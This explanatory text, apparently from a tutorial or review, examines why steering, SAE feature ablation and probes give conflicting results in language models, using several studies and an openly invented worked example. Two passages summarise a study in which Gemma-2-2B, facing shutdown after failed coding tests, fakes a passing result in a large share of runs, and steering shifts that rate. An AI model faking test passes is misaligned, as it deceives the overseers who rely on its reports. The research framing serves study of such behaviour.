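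Subtracting three vectors together is also a bigger change than subtracting one, because the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length is √3 (about 1.7) times as long as each. In Llama-3.1-8B, joint subtraction broke 20.8% of responses to ordinary tasks, while subtracting a single feature at the same coefficient broke none. But subtracting a single feature scaled to the length of the joint vector broke 12.5%. With 24 responses in each group, the difference between 20.8% and 12.5% could easily be due to chance, so the size of the change may explain most of the joint effect in that model.

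Methods can also appear to disagree because they test different directions. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post submitted to the forum LessWrong, put Gemma-2-2B in a scenario where it had failed a coding test seven times, faced shutdown, and could fake a pass. The results are preliminary because the experiments used one small model and LessWrong automatically rejected the post under a rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. Without steering, the model cheated 26% of the time. Steering with a vector for calm and confidence raised this to 44%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 4%. The author also trained probes to predict cheating from the activations during a response. When the probes' directions were subtracted, cheating fell by an average of 0 points according to one judge and about 9 according to another.

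The author concludes that adding directions works and subtracting them does not. However, in another scenario in the same post, subtracting a multiple of a vector built from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions reduced cheating from 65% to 20%. The vectors that worked were mean differences at layer 17, while the ones that failed were probe directions at layer 20. A probe direction is fitted to tell two classes apart, whereas a mean difference measures how their activations differ on average, and this alone could explain the gap. Finding the cause would require adding and subtracting both kinds of vector at both layers.

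### Ablation works but steering does nothing

A feature can be necessary for a task without promoting any particular output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "value-like" features, which carry fixed information such as the country a city is in, from "pointer-like" features, which help with an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In the paper's copying task, the prompt contains a random string of words followed by "enlarged", and later repeats the string, so the model should answer "enlarged". The words change from prompt to prompt, so a feature that helps with copying has to promote a different answer each time.

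Hoang and colleagues looked for pointer-like features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by keeping those active on at least 90% of a task's examples, with a similar requirement for each version of the prompt. They then ablated all of a task's features together at the last token. They used only examples the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The table shows the results for their top-k SAE.

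| Task | Features ablated | Accuracy after ablation (%) | Accuracy after ablating matched features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word from earlier in the prompt | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Apply labels defined in the prompt | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Apply made-up rules | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

These small sets of features matter for the tasks. Two other types of SAE gave the same ordering on every task, although the drops were much smaller for one of them.

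To see whether a single feature has a consistent effect, the researchers removed it in many contexts and recorded the change in the model's scores for all possible next tokens:

Δ_c = (scores without the feature in context c) − (scores with it)

They then computed the average cosine similarity between pairs of these changes. If the feature always promotes the same words, the average is close to 1. Suppose the changes in 16 contexts are equally large but perpendicular to one another. The average cosine is then 0, and the mean of the 16 changes is a quarter (1/√16) as long as each of them. Someone who looked only at the mean would conclude that the feature does little, even though its effect in each context is four times as large.

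Few features in any of the SAEs had effects along one consistent direction. Pointer-like features mostly had diffuse effects, while the effects of value-like features more often stayed within a few dimensions, but usually more than one.

This comparison is somewhat uneven because the two groups were selected by different methods. The value-like set for one SAE contained 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary, whereas the pointer-like sets contained at most 78. Hoang and colleagues also measured the effect of removing a feature, and inferred from that effect that the feature would not provide a stable direction for steering. Such a feature could still strengthen copying in every prompt. To test this, researchers could steer with the feature and measure the probability of the correct word in each prompt, instead of looking for one word that becomes more likely in all of them.

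### A feature is active but has no effect

One preliminary experiment shows that a feature can track a concept closely without controlling it. A researcher fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model on conversations in which the system prompt gave numerical scores for personality traits, such as 0.94 for neuroticism. Some SAE features correlated with the neuroticism score at around 0.9, but steering with them had little or no reliable effect on the responses. Steering with the mean difference in activations between high- and low-neuroticism prompts did change the personality that a judge saw in the responses.

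The features that followed the score were barely aligned with this steering vector. Their median rank by alignment was 7,695, and none were among its 32 largest components. Features that distinguished anxious text from calm text had a median rank of 70, and 11 were among the 32 largest. The researcher suggests that the score-following features detect the number, which the model then has to translate into a personality through several steps.

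The model may not have made that translation. In a test with 90 responses, the neuroticism score in the prompt had almost no correlation (−0.015) with the neuroticism of the response. If the number doesn't affect the model's personality, there is no reason to expect that a feature that detects the number would. The other group's high alignment with the steering vector is also partly built in, because those features and the vector came from similar contrasts between anxious and calm prompts. For refusal, the features that detected harmful requests overlapped substantially with those that controlled refusing, so detection and control aren't always separate.

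Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a measure that could help to identify features that depend on one word or symbol. For each token t in the text, they calculate how sensitive the feature's activity z is to a small change in that token's input vector x_t. They turn these sensitivities into shares and compute their entropy:

p_t = ‖∂z/∂x_t‖² / Σ_s ‖∂z/∂x_s‖²

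H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

H is 0 if the feature depends on a single token and 3 if it depends equally on eight. When a token-level feature was paired with a contextual one, the contextual feature had the higher H 73% to 84% of the time. A high H doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, since a feature that counted commas would also depend on many tokens.

Lin and colleagues applied the measure to features that others had used to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Most of the effective features had low scores and seemed to track positions in the text instead of harmful intent. Successful steering was therefore weak evidence of what the features detect. In another test, steering a reasoning model with high-scoring features raised its accuracy on mathematics problems by 4.6 points, but low-scoring features raised it by 3.8 and random ones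 by 3.6. Most of the improvement apparently did not depend on which features the researchers chose.

### Adding and removing a feature have the same effect

If a feature promotes a behaviour, adding it should increase the behaviour and removing it should reduce it. The disclaimer feature in the steering-grid study didn't follow this rule. The table shows how often Qwen gave a disclaimer such as "as an AI" when asked about itself, with 96 responses at each strength. The last row shows how many responses failed a standard check for repeated words and very short text.

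| Steering coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |
| Responses that failed the check (%) | 10.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

Disclaimers became rarer in both directions. The researchers interpret the contemplative voice at +500 as a second form of the same feature, which its label missed. However, the standard check was too lenient. A stricter check for repeated phrases and limited vocabulary passed 89 of 96 responses without steering but only 12 at +500, because most of the contemplative responses were repetitive.

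The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is better. Steering against a feature labelled as disclaimers and comparisons with humans reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share of responses written as "we" from 6% to 100%. Of these responses, 89% passed the stricter check. The label therefore covers only part of what the direction does, and a loss of coherence can't explain the result.

Another Qwen feature, labelled as metaphysical questions, was supposed to promote philosophical vocabulary. At a steering strength of +1000, only 1.4% of responses contained that vocabulary, but 89% were loops or nonsense, so the apparent reversal was misleading. The researchers also screened Qwen's 50 top-ranked features for the same kind of switch and found no further convincing case. They don't conclude that switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths needed to change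 its style.

*Emotion steering moves cheat* reports a similar result for an SAE feature whose activity helped to predict cheating. Setting the feature to zero raised cheating by about 25 points, and so did setting it to a high value. The author suspects that either change disrupts the model's deliberation. Both interventions also made the judge label every response as a rationalisation, but different judges barely agreed on that label, so this is weak evidence. A better test would be to ablate and amplify random features with similar activity. If that also raised cheating by about 25 points, the increase would not be specific to this feature.

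### Results that change with strength, layer and context

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce well-known SAE results from Anthropic in Llama-3.1-8B. The basic method worked. A coffee feature at layer 18 was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. Steering with this feature at a coefficient of 2 changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee.

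Other features were more sensitive to the coefficient. With a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at 5 but tea at 6 and 8, and the grammar started to get worse at 8. A feature for pigeons made the model name the American robin at 2, 5 and 10.

Ronge and colleagues regard these results as signs of fragility, but each comes from a single sampled response. Suppose the probability of "tennis" is 2% without steering, 15% at a coefficient of 1 and 60% at 2. The effect grows smoothly, but a single response at 1 would probably name another sport. Measuring the probability, or sampling a hundred responses, would distinguish an erratic effect from a steady one. The definition of the coefficient also matters. In the main text, it multiplies a feature's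 existing activity, which would do nothing where the feature is off, while in the appendix it multiplies the feature's vector.

Ronge and colleagues observed that steering tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little influence in late ones, but they didn't measure this systematically. The same coefficient is usually a smaller relative change in late layers. The researchers also found three features labelled "references to coffee", at layers 6, 19 and 29, that differed in both activity and steering effects. Each layer had its own SAE, so the three may not have been the same feature despite their shared label.

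The layer 29 feature was also active on "coffin". When the researchers steered against it, a story about a funeral mentioned a casket instead. Both results fit a feature for the letters "coff", so activity and steering agree and only the label is wrong. A layer 18 feature labelled as wine and coffee had a different problem, which was that its activity depended on context. It was active after phrases such as "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. Someone who tested it only on sentences about cups of coffee would have found perfect agreement with the label.

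### A mixed result, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know how a model recognises urgent messages to a support desk. The model labels 80% of 200 urgent messages and 10% of 200 routine messages as urgent. The researchers compute v, the difference between the mean activations for urgent and routine messages at the last token, and run the three tests with an SAE at layer 14. The numbers here are invented.

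| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | Steering: 14; probe: 15 | Both peaks move by up to two layers when the data are resampled |
| Highest cosine with an SAE feature | 0.22 | 5 of 100 unrelated concepts reach at least 0.30 |
| Steering routine messages with 4v | "Urgent" answers rise from 10% to 70% | A formality vector of the same length: 14% |
| Steering with v rebuilt from 20 features | 25% | The remainder: 58% |
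| Ablating those 20 features on urgent messages | "Urgent" answers fall from 80% to 76% | Matched features: 77% |

The layers agree, and steering works. But no single autoencoder feature matches the steering vector. Steering with the vector rebuilt from autoencoder features preserves only 15 of the original effect's 60 points, and ablating those features has no more effect than ablating matched control features.

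The disagreement has at least three possible explanations. The SAE may lack a feature for urgency that the model uses. The 20 features may matter, but the model may also store the same information elsewhere, such as at earlier tokens. Or steering may work only because adding 4v pushes the activations off-distribution. The last is a real concern because the researchers added four times the average gap between urgent and routine messages along v.

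Two further experiments can separate these explanations without using the SAE. The first sets the component along v in routine messages to its average in urgent ones, and the second does the reverse. Both keep the component within the range that the model normally produces.

| Explanation | "Urgent" answers to routine messages, component raised | "Urgent" answers to urgent messages, component lowered |
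|---|---|---|
| Missing SAE feature | Rise | Fall |
| Redundant mechanism | Rise | Hardly change |
| Off-distribution steering | Hardly change | Hardly change |

These predictions for redundancy assume that either copy is enough to produce the answer. If the model averaged the two copies, both experiments would have a partial effect.

Suppose the share of "urgent" answers rises from 10% to 41% for routine messages and falls from 80% to 47% for urgent ones. The margins of error for these changes are 8 and 9 points, and the same experiments with a formality vector change the shares by at most 3 points. The model therefore responds to v at natural sizes and depends on it. This suggests that the SAE lacks a feature for the concept, though the concept could instead be spread over far more than 20 features.

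A larger SAE for the same layer can help to identify the cause. Say one of its features has a cosine of 0.58 with v and is active on 71% of new urgent messages and 4% of routine ones. Ablating this feature lowers the share of "urgent" answers from 80% to 58%, while ablating a matched feature lowers it only to 79%. The first SAE evidently lacked a usable feature for urgency. If the larger SAE had no such feature either, the researchers could rebuild v from 200 features instead of 20 and check whether the steering effect returned.

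If raising the component worked but lowering it did nothing, the researchers should look for a copy by lowering the component at earlier tokens as well. If neither had any effect, the success of steering with 4v would no longer be evidence about how the model recognises urgency. If only lowering worked, v would be necessary but not enough, and the researchers could look for other features that must also be present.

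### Refuting a claim and narrowing it

The urgency example refutes the claim that the 20 features account for the model's judgment of urgency. It doesn't refute the claim that the model uses the direction v, because that claim doesn't depend on the first SAE.

A disagreement narrows a claim when it shows where the claim stops holding. Steering that works at layer 14 but not layer 25 limits the claim to certain layers, and a sentiment direction that works much better on template reviews than on ordinary sentences limits it to certain texts. The coffin result replaces the original claim with a different one, because the feature controls something other than the concept of coffee.

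A failed test is strong evidence against a claim only if the test would probably have succeeded had the claim been true. In the earlier Bayesian example, each test passed a correct direction with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. After two passes, the probability that the direction carries the concept was 0.75. If a third test with unrelated errors fails, it drops to

(0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46

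Now suppose the third test is weak and passes a correct direction only 40% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability only to

(0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.72

Researchers can check how weak a test is by running it on concepts for which they already have good evidence. If ablating SAE features has no effect for any of ten such concepts, finding no effect for an eleventh means very little.

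Narrowing a claim can also protect it from all evidence, because anyone can explain a failed test by adding that the feature works only at certain strengths, in certain layers or for certain prompts. The narrower claim needs its own test on new data, with a prediction made in advance. The steering-grid researchers ran such a test. They had found that joint steering damaged Qwen's responses mainly when they subtracted the features, and damaged Gemma's in both directions but more when they added them. They proposed that a model's normal behaviour determines which direction has an effect, and predicted that Llama would respond to addition. It responded to both, and they reported that their rule had been right for only one model in three.
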